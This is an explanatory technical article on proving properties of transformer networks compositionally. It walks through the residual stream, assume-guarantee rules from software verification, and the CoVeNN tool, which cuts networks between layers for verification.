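# Assume-guarantee verification of neural network modules that share a residual stream

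## What are the modules, what do they share, and what would be proved?

Assume-guarantee verification is a method for proving that a system with several parts behaves correctly. An engineer proves one conditional statement about each part: if its inputs satisfy a stated assumption, then its outputs satisfy a stated guarantee. A further argument combines these statements into a conclusion about the whole system. The method comes from software verification, where a whole program is often too large to check in one piece. Neural networks pose the same problem, and interpretability research, which studies what a trained network computes internally, offers candidates for the parts. In the networks behind current language models, however, the parts all read from and add their results to one shared vector, the residual stream, instead of communicating through separate connections.

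### The shared vector

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of *d* numbers for each token position. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, *d* runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts out as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token. A stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{k-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer *k*, then, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,

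$$h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = h'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k).$$

Substituting each layer into the next turns the stream after layer $\ell$ into one long sum, with the embedding $h_0$ as its first term:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\bigl(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\bigr).$$

The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector and so makes each module's input depend on everything else in the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

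An attention block runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much weight the head gives to each position it can attend to, and the values are the content it moves. The head averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the receiving position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each entry of the product (a neuron) through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. A module "reads" the stream when it does the first multiplication and "writes" to it when it does the addition.

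The stream has fewer dimensions than these components could fill. A single head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. But one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer network, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. A written value stays in the sum, but a later module can cancel it by reading it and writing its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this to free up space.

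### Additive, but not linear in the input

Elhage and colleagues called the structure of the stream "deeply linear" because every block begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix and ends by adding a matrix product back in. Hewitt, in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is linear *in*. It is linear in the vectors that the blocks wrote, because it is their sum, with every weight equal to 1. He argues that this fact is of little use, because a network with no residual connections is linear in the same sense, with weight 1 on the latest block's vector and weight 0 on all earlier ones.

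Linearity in the input would be much more useful, but it does not hold. If it did, a vector *v* added to the stream at one layer would appear at later layers as *v* or some simple function of *v*. Instead, every later block reads the altered stream and writes something different from what it would have written. Hewitt attributes this mainly to the MLP's nonlinear function and to normalisation, and partly to attention, which brings in information from other positions.

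Doubling a change to the residual stream can more than double the change after the next module, even though the stream is always the exact sum of its previous value and the module's output. Suppose a one-dimensional stream holds 1, and the next module reads its value *h* and adds max(0, *h* − 2). With no change, the module adds 0 and the stream stays at 1. If we first add 3, the module reads 4 and adds 2, so the stream ends at 6, an increase of 5. If we first add 6 instead, the module reads 7 and adds 5, so the stream ends at 12, an increase of 11.

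The sum is still useful in a proof about modules, because it lets the prover attribute every part of the stream to the module that wrote it. It does not show how one module's write affects the modules downstream. Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the stream often steers a model's behaviour roughly as intended, but this is an empirical finding about trained networks that the architecture does not guarantee, so a proof cannot assume it.

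### Modules, features and circuits

A module is any part of a network that a proof treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP, a group of weights, or a larger combination of these. The prover chooses the modules, and the architecture's own divisions need not be the best choice. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes a controlled case in which transformers learn sequences with several independent hidden factors and the required computation is known in advance. The factors occupy orthogonal directions of the residual stream, but the heads need not divide the work by factor, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions to each factor. A specification for a single head could therefore be hard to write even when the computation as a whole separates cleanly by factor.

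A feature is a property of the input (for example, being in French) that the network represents, usually as a direction in the stream. If the unit vector *φ* is that direction, the dot product of *φ* with the stream measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with it.

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. At most *d* directions can be mutually orthogonal in *d* dimensions, so the features lie along directions that are only nearly orthogonal, and reading one feature also picks up some of the others. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but that can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

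A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers test such claims by patching. They replace an internal activation (any value the network computes on the way to its output) with another value, run the rest of the computation, and compare the outputs. They may replace the activations inside the circuit to see how much of the behaviour disappears, or all those outside it to see how much survives.

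Both tests yield averages over a chosen set of prompts. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers looking for the heads and MLPs behind a capability define the capability by a dataset and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. Success can be good evidence about a mechanism, but it is no guarantee for prompts outside the dataset, and often not for each prompt inside it, because an average can hide individual failures.

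### What a verifier returns

Formal verification of a neural network *f* starts from a set of inputs *X*, defined by a condition called the precondition, and a property *P* of the output, called the postcondition. The task is to prove that *f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*, or to find an *x* in *X* for which it does not. A standard example is a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the situation in the air, and five outputs. Ten properties specify which advisories are acceptable for which ranges of the inputs. Even for networks this small, the first attempts to verify the properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The example comes from an annual contest for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*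 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition.

A tool can prove the property, return an input that violates it, or reach no result within the time limit. Under the usual definitions, given in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), a verifier is sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it also produces one or the other in finite time for any network. Many fast verifiers are sound but not complete. When one of these fails to prove a property, a counterexample may or may not exist, as *Vehicle* (2022) points out.

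The incomplete verifiers mostly work by computing sound bounds. A sound bound holds for every input in the stated set, although it may be loose. Suppose that *x* lies between 0 and 1, that one module writes *x* along some direction of the stream, and that another writes −*x* along the same direction. The two outputs cancel, so their sum is zero. A verifier that bounds each module separately gets [0, 1] for the first and [−1, 0] for the second, which add to [−1, 1]. This bound is correct but much too wide, because the separate bounds don't record that both modules depend on the same *x*. Any method that verifies modules one at a time can lose this kind of information.

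One of the image classifiers in the competition shows how much a proof differs from a test score. The network classified 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. The verifier then had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove that no change of at most 2/255 in each pixel value would make the network's answer wrong. It succeeded for 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on another 6.58%. That leaves about 11% that count as correct in the test score, although for each of them a nearly identical image exists that the network gets wrong.

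Even if a verification algorithm is sound, its implementation can contain bugs that make the guarantee wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results and claimed violations without a counterexample, and found one for the competition's winning tool, 94 for the tool in fourth place and 955 for an early prototype. Because the right answer is usually unknown, the organisers have long relied on contradictions between tools to find errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) plants counterexamples in the test problems, so a tool that claims to prove one of those properties must be wrong. Even without bugs, a guarantee can fail because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas the network runs in rounded arithmetic.

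The reason to divide a network into modules for verification is its size. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and no attention. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they use a simpler kind of normalisation in place of the usual one. Verification may be possible for larger networks than those in the competition, but these are all far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters.

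### Three strengths of claim

The word "guarantee" covers claims of quite different reach, and they differ in the set of inputs behind them.

The strongest claim holds for all inputs in a continuous region. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) defines the input specification as a connected region of the input space. Such a region has infinitely many points, so running the network on them one at a time cannot prove the claim, and the verifier has to reason about whole sets at once. Text does not fit this form well. One benchmark in the competition takes a sentence, generates rewordings that preserve its meaning, converts each into a vector with a language model, and finds the smallest box that contains the vectors. The verifier then proves that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers many points that presumably correspond to no sentence,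 and it leaves out the language model, which is by far the larger network.

A claim can also hold for every member of a finite list. Text is discrete, so all inputs up to a fixed length form such a list, and running the network on each could in principle prove the property. This takes a million runs for three positions and 100 symbols, but about 10⁴⁷ for ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) encounter the same growth for outputs in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, since the number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. A test set is also a finite list, so a perfect score proves the property only for the items in it.

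The weakest claim is that the property holds with high probability over some distribution. Here one draws *n* independent samples and counts failures. If there are none, the classical Clopper-Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to harmful outputs, puts the true failure rate at no more than

$$\bar p = 1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n},$$

where *α* is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. With *α* = 0.01 and 1,000 clean samples the limit is about 0.53%. So there are two allowances for error: the system may fail at a rate up to $\bar p$, and the statement that it fails no more often may itself be wrong. The result also belongs to the distribution sampled. In their setting this is the model's own random choice of words in answer to one fixed prompt, and a different prompt needs a new set of samples.

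A statement about a probability can still be proved. Nazeri and colleagues search part of the tree of possible responses and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the harmful ones they find. Any harmful responses they miss could only increase the total, so the sum is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, as defined by the classifier's labels. This bound can show that a model is at least that dangerous, but showing that a model is safe would take an upper bound.

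### From the module to the network

The specification of a whole network concerns its inputs and outputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that such properties don't specify how the network reaches its answer. A module's inputs and outputs are vectors inside the network, so whoever specifies the module has to decide which stream vectors to assume it receives and what it must write to the stream in response. Interpretability is supposed to supply the knowledge needed to make those decisions.

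Suppose each module meets its own specification. An early head is meant to mark texts that contain a password, and a proof establishes that for every such text it writes at least 1 along a direction *u* of the stream. A late MLP is meant to block the answer, and a second proof establishes that it does so whenever the stream's component along *u* is at least 0.5. Between them, a module with an unrelated task writes −0.7 along *u*. If the head writes exactly 1 and nothing else contributes along *u*, the MLP reads 0.3 and the network outputs the answer. Both proofs remain valid, because the head wrote at least 1 and the MLP's specification doesn't cover values below 0.5. If each module meets its own specification, what else must hold for the network to meet its specification?

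## How does assume-guarantee reasoning prove a whole from its parts?

The two proofs in the password example cannot yet be combined, because nothing shows that the value the head writes along *u* is still large enough when the MLP reads it. Software verification has rules for combining such proofs, and these rules show which step is missing.

### The triple

The basic statement is a triple of an assumption *A*, a component *M* and a guarantee *P*, written $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle P\rangle$. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) defines the triple as true if every system that contains *M* and satisfies *A* also satisfies *P*. Together, *A* and *P* form a contract. If *M* needs no assumption, *A* is "true".

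Assume-guarantee reasoning extends the preconditions and postconditions of ordinary programs to systems in which several processes run at once. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, specified each process in a message-passing network by such a pair of assertions. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits Pnueli with the version for model checking, which automatically searches the states a system can reach. Ten processes with 100 states each can reach as many as 10²⁰ combined states.

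Few components work correctly in every environment, so a useful guarantee usually needs an assumption about the environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit whose input lines should each carry 0 or 1. If one line carries a voltage of 1/2, the output may leave its intended range.

For a module that reads and writes the residual stream, the assumption *A* and the guarantee *P* can be sets of stream vectors. The module adds *M*(*h*) to the stream *h*, giving *F*(*h*) = *h* + *M*(*h*), and the triple holds if *F*(*h*) lies in *P* for every *h* in *A*. The guarantee therefore describes the whole stream after the module has written to it, including what was there before.

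### Modules in a row

The sequential rule joins two triples that share a middle statement *B*:

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle B\rangle \qquad \langle B\rangle\,M_2\,\langle C\rangle}{\langle A\rangle\,M_1;M_2\,\langle C\rangle}$$

The line means "therefore", and the semicolon means that *M*₂ runs after *M*₁. The rule holds because, for any *h* in *A*, the triple for *M*₁ guarantees that *F*₁(*h*) is in *B*, and the triple for *M*₂ then guarantees that *F*₂(*F*₁(*h*)) is in *C*. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) proves the corresponding rule for any number of components by induction on the component's place in the chain.

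A guarantee may be stronger than the next module's assumption. If $\langle A\rangle\,M\,\langle P\rangle$ holds, then so does $\langle A'\rangle\,M\,\langle P'\rangle$ for any $A'$ contained in $A$ and any $P'$ that contains $P$. An input in $A'$ is also in $A$, so the output is in $P$ and therefore in $P'$. In the password example, the head's guarantee is stronger than the MLP's assumption, so the proof would be complete if the MLP came directly after the head.

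But a third module writes to the stream between them, so the chain also needs a triple for that module: if the stream's component along *u* is at least 1 before the module, it is at least 0.5 afterwards. That triple is false because the module can write −0.7 along *u*. It would be true if the module never wrote less than −0.5. Every module between the head and the MLP needs such a statement, even if its task has nothing to do with passwords, and if there are several, together they must not lower the component by more than 0.5. Software verification has standard tools for proving that one component preserves another's guarantee, including rely-guarantee reasoning and the frame rule.

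### Components that run at the same time

Two processes that exchange messages have no obvious first and second. The simplest rule for them, with ∥ for running together, is

$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\,M_1\,\langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\,M_2\,\langle A\rangle}{\langle \mathrm{true}\rangle\,M_1\parallel M_2\,\langle P\rangle}$$

*M*₂ satisfies *A* in any surroundings, so the combined system satisfies *A*. The combined system also contains *M*₁, so by the other triple it satisfies *P*.

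Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small communication channel. The sender accepts an input, passes it on and waits for an acknowledgement. The receiver takes the input, produces an output and then acknowledges. Inputs and outputs must alternate, starting with an input. The sender can't guarantee this alone, because it would accept a second input after a premature acknowledgement. It can guarantee it if no acknowledgement comes before the output, and the receiver satisfies that assumption.

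The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the combined system satisfies *P*, some *A* makes both triples true. The full behaviour of *M*₂ always works as *A*, and *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) uses this choice to prove completeness for communicating programs. However, checking *M*₁ against the full behaviour of *M*₂ amounts to checking the whole system. The rule saves work only if a much simpler assumption than *M*₂ also makes both triples true.

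### Why circular reasoning fails, and how time repairs it

In the parallel rule, *M*₂ has to satisfy *A* without help from *M*₁. Often, though, each component depends on the other, so that *M*₁ guarantees *B* assuming *A*, and *M*₂ guarantees *A* assuming *B*. These two guarantees alone don't prove that *A* and *B* hold, because each assumes what the other is meant to establish.

This rule is unsound. Suppose one component copies *x* to *y* and the other copies *y* to *x*. Each satisfies the contract "if my input is 0, my output is 0", so the rule would imply that *x* = *y* = 0. But *x* = *y* = 1 is also consistent with both components. The contracts require only that *x* = 0 implies *y* = 0 and vice versa, and both implications are true when neither variable is 0.

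Abadi and Lamport study two processes that run over time, each copying the other's output, with both outputs starting at 0. Suppose each process guarantees that its output stays 0 as long as its input does. The circular argument then correctly proves that both outputs always equal 0, because whichever process changed its output first would violate its contract by doing so while its input was still 0. Now suppose each process instead guarantees that its output eventually equals 1, assuming that its input eventually does. Both processes meet this contract too, yet their outputs stay at 0 forever. This guarantee can't be violated at a particular moment, so there is no first violation to rule out. The circular argument works for safety properties, which can become false only through a violation at a particular moment.

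The contract also has to account for timing. Abadi and Lamport point out that a plain implication from assumption to guarantee is too weak, because it allows a component to break its guarantee first and the environment to break the assumption later. They require instead that the guarantee hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. The proof is then an ordinary induction. Both guarantees hold at the start, because neither assumption has been broken yet. If both guarantees have held up to step *t*, both assumptions have too, and therefore both guarantees hold at step *t* + 1.

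Namjoshi and Trefler also describe a rule in which a guarantee may rely on other guarantees at the same step, as long as these dependencies follow a fixed order without loops. The rule is sound because, if any guarantee failed, there would be an earliest step with a failure and, among the guarantees that fail at that step, one that comes first in the order. Everything that guarantee relied on was true, so its contract rules out the failure.

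### Depth and tokens

These rules were made for programs and hardware. Their application to a transformer below is derived from the architecture and is not a published theorem.

A forward pass, the computation that turns text into scores for the next token, has no loops. Each module reads only the embedding and what earlier modules wrote, so the proof can use induction over depth instead of time. The prover chooses sets $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$ of permitted stream states, shows that every permitted input starts in $S_0$, and proves $\langle S_{i-1}\rangle\,M_i\,\langle S_i\rangle$ for each module. It follows that the final stream lies in $S_n$. Because attention moves information between positions, each set must describe the vectors at all positions together.

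Heads in the same layer need slightly different treatment because they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. A contract for one head therefore can't assume that another head in its layer has already written something. The prover gives all the heads the same assumption and adds up their guarantees. If one head writes between 0.6 and 1 along *u* and another writes between −0.2 and 0.1, together they add between 0.4 and 1.1. This bound is sound but may be loose. The MLP in that layer reads the stream after the heads have written, so its contract can rely on the sum.

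Text generation does contain a loop. The model chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so an early head reads the embedding of a token that a late MLP helped to choose. If the two modules' contracts depend on each other, depth alone no longer supplies an order. The induction has to run over tokens as well:

1. Choose a property *I* of texts, and check that the prompt satisfies it.
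2. Assume that the text so far satisfies *I*, and prove by induction over depth that the text still satisfies *I* after the model appends the next token.
3. Conclude that every text the model generates from that prompt satisfies *I*.

In *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982) used a closely related argument, an induction on the number of messages the processes had sent. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), on routing in computer networks, describes the two ways to break a circle of assumptions: fixing an order over the components, or making time explicit in the statements to be proved. A generating transformer needs both, with tokens as the time steps and depth as the order within each step.

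Induction over tokens is also restricted to safety properties. Given the prompt "A", a model that always repeats the last token generates A forever, and induction proves that every token is A. The model would also produce a B after any B, but it doesn't follow that a B will ever appear. Similarly, induction can prove that a model never prints the password, but not that it eventually answers the question.

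If the model chooses tokens by ordinary random sampling, every token in the vocabulary has some positive probability, so a guarantee that excludes a token can't hold with certainty. The prover has to either specify a stricter rule, such as always choosing the highest-scoring token, or prove a probabilistic guarantee instead.

### Finding the assumption in the middle

The rules are easy to prove, and most of the difficulty in using them lies in choosing the statements that link the components. In the sequential rule, *B* must contain everything *M*₁ can produce from *A*, and nothing from which *M*₂ would miss *C*:

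$$F_1(A)\;\subseteq\;B\;\subseteq\;\{h : F_2(h)\in C\}.$$

For the head and an MLP directly after it, any condition of the form "at least *c* along *u*" works if *c* is between 0.5 and 1. In a trained network, both outer sets may be complicated shapes in thousands of dimensions, and the prover needs a simple set that fits between them.

Proving a property by induction often requires proving additional claims alongside it. In an example from Namjoshi and Trefler, two programs pass four true-or-false values around in a circle, and all four start out true. Two of the values are therefore always true, but an induction that mentions only these two fails because their next values come from the other two. The induction succeeds once it includes the claim that the other two are also always true.

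Namjoshi and Trefler also prove that, when the initial assumption concerns only variables the components share, such added claims need to mention only those variables. They expect a well-designed program to have few shared variables. The result helps little with a transformer, because every module can read all *d* numbers of the stream at its position.

Assume-guarantee reasoning did not make software verification easy. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, report that the method offered no instant solutions and that success depended critically on constructing suitable abstractions of the components. Lamport was blunter, subtitling *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder".

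Păsăreanu and colleagues later automated the search for an assumption using L\*, an algorithm that learns an unknown set of action sequences through queries about it. The target is the weakest assumption, which admits exactly those environments in which *M*₁ satisfies *P*. L\* proposes a candidate, and a model checker tests it against both triples of the parallel rule. If *M*₁ can still violate *P* under the candidate, the candidate is too permissive, and the checker returns the violating sequence to L\*. If *M*₂ does something the candidate forbids, the checker runs that sequence on *M*₁. If *M*₁ then violates *P*, the system has a real error. Otherwise the candidate was too strict, and L\* relaxes it. For finite-state components, the loop always ends with a proof or a real counterexample.

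In the channel example, the first candidate allowed any mixture of sends and acknowledgements but no outputs. The checker found that the sending component could then accept an input, send it, receive an acknowledgement and accept another input. The second candidate forbade an acknowledgement directly after the first send and passed both tests.

A smaller interface can make the assumption much simpler. In a system with one server and two clients, L\* found an assumption with eight states when it used all eight actions the server and clients share. Four of those actions were enough for the proof, and they gave an assumption with three states. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore start with few actions and add more only when a spurious counterexample shows they are needed.

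The savings in their experiments, which deliberately included properties known to be hard for the method, were uneven. On a model of the Mars Exploration Rovers' flight software with six competing users, the modular proof took 92 seconds, while checking the whole system at once exceeded the resource limits. With five users, the modular proof was slightly slower, taking 35 seconds while the whole-system check took 28. On a model of a petrol station with five customers, the modular proof took 47 seconds and the whole-system check took 0.8.

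Other methods automate parts of the work. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou start from a simplified version of a component and add detail where the proof needs it. In *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*, Nam and Alur also automate the division into components. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) give each component a contract and search for a local invariant, a statement that stays true at every step the component takes. The local invariants together form an invariant of the whole system. Dardik and Kang applied this method to an industrial database protocol that they say no existing automatic method of this kind can handle, though part of their own procedure was manual.

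L\* in this form learns finite-state assumptions over a finite list of actions, whereas the residual stream holds real-valued vectors. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) finds assumptions for a whole network with continuous inputs. It clusters inputs with known labels, then uses a verifier to check whether the network treats the inputs around each cluster consistently. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this method produced 177 proved regions. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives certain specified wrong advisories. The proofs don't cover inputs outside these regions.

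In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an aeroplane that steers along a taxiway using a network's estimates of its position. They automatically computed the weakest assumption about those estimates under which the plane stays on the taxiway. They judged it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy this assumption, so they proposed checking the network's outputs against it while the plane is moving.

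## Does the proof go through when a network is cut between layers?

The sequential rule needs a statement about the values that pass from one part of a network to the next, but for a trained network nobody knows in advance which statement will work. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVeNN, a tool that automates the search. It cuts a network into subnetworks that run one after another, looks for a suitable statement at each cut, and passes the subnetworks to an existing verifier.

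Duong and colleagues were motivated by memory limits. The strongest verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), and they need more memory as the network gets deeper. The team tested two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on residual networks, which are image classifiers made of blocks that add their result to their input, much as a transformer's layers add to the stream. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, both tools could handle up to nine blocks, but at 12 blocks both ran out of memory on all ten properties. Moving such problems to the main processor didn't help, because either the operating system stopped the run or a single pass of computing bounds took more than half an hour.

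### Choosing the cuts

A network's computation graph has a node for each operation and an arrow for each value that one operation passes to another. A cut is a set of values in this graph through which all information from input to output must pass. Any series of cuts divides the network into subnetworks $N_1, \dots, N_K$, each of which computes its output from the values at the cut before it.

CoVeNN favours cuts at layer inputs, because existing verifiers handle the resulting subnetworks well. It also favours cuts with few values, so that the statement it has to find has fewer dimensions, and later cuts over earlier ones, to reduce the imprecision of the bounds at the cut. It makes the subnetworks as large as the verifier can manage, so that there are few of them.

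The width of a cut depends on where it falls relative to a residual block. Between two blocks, a single vector holds everything that later blocks will use. A cut through the middle of a block has to carry both the block's half-finished result and its original input, which has yet to be added. In a transformer, the narrow cuts likewise lie just before each attention block and each MLP, but even these must include the stream at every token position. With 1,000 tokens and *d* = 4,096, every cut between layers carries about four million numbers.

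### Searching for the assumption

At each cut, CoVeNN looks for a box, which is a separate interval for each value. It starts with coarse boxes. The verifier computes sound intervals for the values at the first cut, uses them as the input region of the second subnetwork to compute intervals at the second cut, and continues this way to the output. If the output intervals already imply the property, the proof is finished.

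Usually they are too wide. CoVeNN then searches, by following gradients, for inputs that make each value at the cut as small or as large as possible. The interval it finds this way, from $L_s$ to $U_s$, may be too narrow, because the search can miss more extreme inputs. The coarse interval, from $L_o$ to $U_o$, is certainly wide enough. The candidate assumption lies between the two:

$$L = L_s - F\,(L_s - L_o), \qquad U = U_s + F\,(U_o - U_s).$$

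The factor *F* ranges from 0, where the candidate is the sampled interval, to 1, where it is the coarse interval. To save time, CoVeNN forms candidates only for a fixed number of neurons, those with the widest intervals.

The candidate is a guess, so the verifier has to check it. For a lower limit *L* on a value *Y*, the verifier returns a number *δ* for which it has proved *Y* − *L* ≥ *δ*. If *δ* is zero or more, the candidate holds. If *δ* is negative, the verifier has not proved the candidate, but it has proved *Y* ≥ *L* + *δ*, so CoVeNN uses this looser limit instead. The looser limit is often still better than the previous one. Upper limits work the same way in the other direction. CoVeNN passes the new intervals to the next subnetwork and repeats the procedure for up to four rounds.

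Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network cut into two subnetworks. The inputs satisfy −2 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1, and the property is that the first output exceeds the second. Two neurons, *n*₁ and *n*₂, carry the values at the cut.

1. The coarse bounds are −5 ≤ *n*₁ ≤ 5 and −10 ≤ *n*₂ ≤ 10. They are sound for the first subnetwork, but the verifier can't prove the property of the second subnetwork from them.
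2. Sampling finds values of *n*₁ between −2 and 2 and values of *n*₂ between −4 and 4.
3. CoVeNN proposes −3 ≤ *n*₁ ≤ 3 and −5 ≤ *n*₂ ≤ 5. The verifier fails to prove that the first subnetwork stays within these limits.
4. The bounds it did prove are looser by 1 for *n*₁ and by 2 for *n*₂, which gives −4 ≤ *n*₁ ≤ 4 and −7 ≤ *n*₂ ≤ 7. From these the verifier proves the property of the second subnetwork, and the sequential rule completes the proof.

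The numbers in step 3 are only illustrative, since a single factor of one third would give ±3 and ±6. The proof does not depend on how CoVeNN arrived at the candidate, because the verifier checks the final bounds.

CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown", never a counterexample. If the second subnetwork fails somewhere in the box, it may fail only on values that no permitted input produces. The method is therefore incomplete even when the underlying verifier is complete.

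A proof that CoVeNN assembles from several verifier calls is sound only if the verifier is correct in every call the proof uses.

### What the cuts made possible

Duong and colleagues evaluated CoVeNN on seven networks and 140 properties, 20 for each network. Four were residual networks with 6 to 36 blocks, and their properties required that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. Their properties required that the reconstruction of a slightly altered image stay close to the original.

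By cutting the networks, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties with NeuralSAT as its verifier, nearly seven times the 14 that NeuralSAT proved alone. The table breaks down the results reported in the draft that Duong and colleagues submitted to the conference. The draft's totals match the slides of their talk. "Cut only" means that CoVeNN used the coarse intervals without refining them.

| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | Cut only | Cut and refined | Subnetworks |
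|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 1–2 |
| VAE, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| VAE, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 residual blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| 12 residual blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 18 residual blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 36 residual blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | 45 | 95 | |

The factor of seven depends on the choice of networks, because the gain comes from problems that otherwise would not fit on the GPU. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools could not handle. On the smallest residual network, CoVeNN made no cut and proved as many properties as NeuralSAT. In the separate memory test, the two also proved the same number at three, six and nine blocks. At 12, 18 and 36 blocks, where the other tools had run out of memory, CoVeNN proved seven, eight and six of the ten properties.

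Refinement helped some networks much more than others. It doubled the number of proofs for the network with 18 blocks and added none for those with 12 and 36. For the basic VAE, it narrowed the intervals of about 91% of the neurons at the cuts, by about 31%, and raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20. In the network with 36 blocks, it narrowed the intervals of only about 1% of the neurons at the cuts.

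Refinement takes extra time because the verifier has to run on each subnetwork and then again in every round. Duong and colleagues acknowledge this overhead but don't consider it exorbitant. With a limit of one hour per problem, refinement was still running when time ran out on 15 of the 20 deep VAE problems. Refining more neurons per round does not necessarily help, because the extra checks use up the hour. The best setting refined 128 neurons per round and gave 95 proofs, compared with 83 for 64 neurons and 91 or 92 for 256. Changing *F* made little difference.

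No tool in the study reached a result for 42 of the 140 properties, so it is unknown whether they hold. CoVeNN proved fewer properties, 59, when it used α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier. Most of the shortfall was on the VAEs, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations don't support.

These networks are still small. The one with 36 blocks has 110 layers and about a million neurons, but only 706,000 parameters because its layers reuse the same weights across the image.

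### Why nothing passes around a cut

CoVeNN's proofs combine because the values at each cut fully determine the rest of the computation. A proof about the next subnetwork therefore needs assumptions only about those values.

In the password example, the two proofs cover the head and the MLP but not the module between them. If we cut the network after the head and before the MLP, that module is in the middle subnetwork. The verifier then has to compute how this subnetwork changes the component along *u*. The computation shows that a value of 1 can drop to 0.3, so the proof fails at a definite step. Without the cuts, both proofs are valid, and it is easy to overlook that neither covers the module in between.

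Cutting between layers thus handles interference because every subnetwork contains all the heads and MLPs in its range of layers. The verifier must analyse them together.

### What intervals lose at a residual addition

If we divide the work further by verifying one module at a time and adding its output interval to the stream's afterwards, we miss cancellation, as we did with the two modules that write *x* and −*x*. For example, suppose the stream holds *x*, which is between 0 and 1, and a module writes −*x*. The new value is always 0, but adding the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 1].

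The loss follows from the rule for adding intervals. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) describes each interval by its centre and its deviation, the distance from the centre to either end. Adding two intervals adds their centres and their deviations. Here the centres, 0.5 and −0.5, cancel, but the deviations are both 0.5 and add up to 1, because a deviation is never negative.

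The error compounds over many layers. Suppose every block writes −*h*/2 to the stream, which halves its value *h*. If *h* starts in [−1, 1], its true range after ten blocks is about ±0.001. Adding separate intervals for *h* and the write gives ±1.5 after the first block, ±2.25 after the second, and about ±58 after the tenth.

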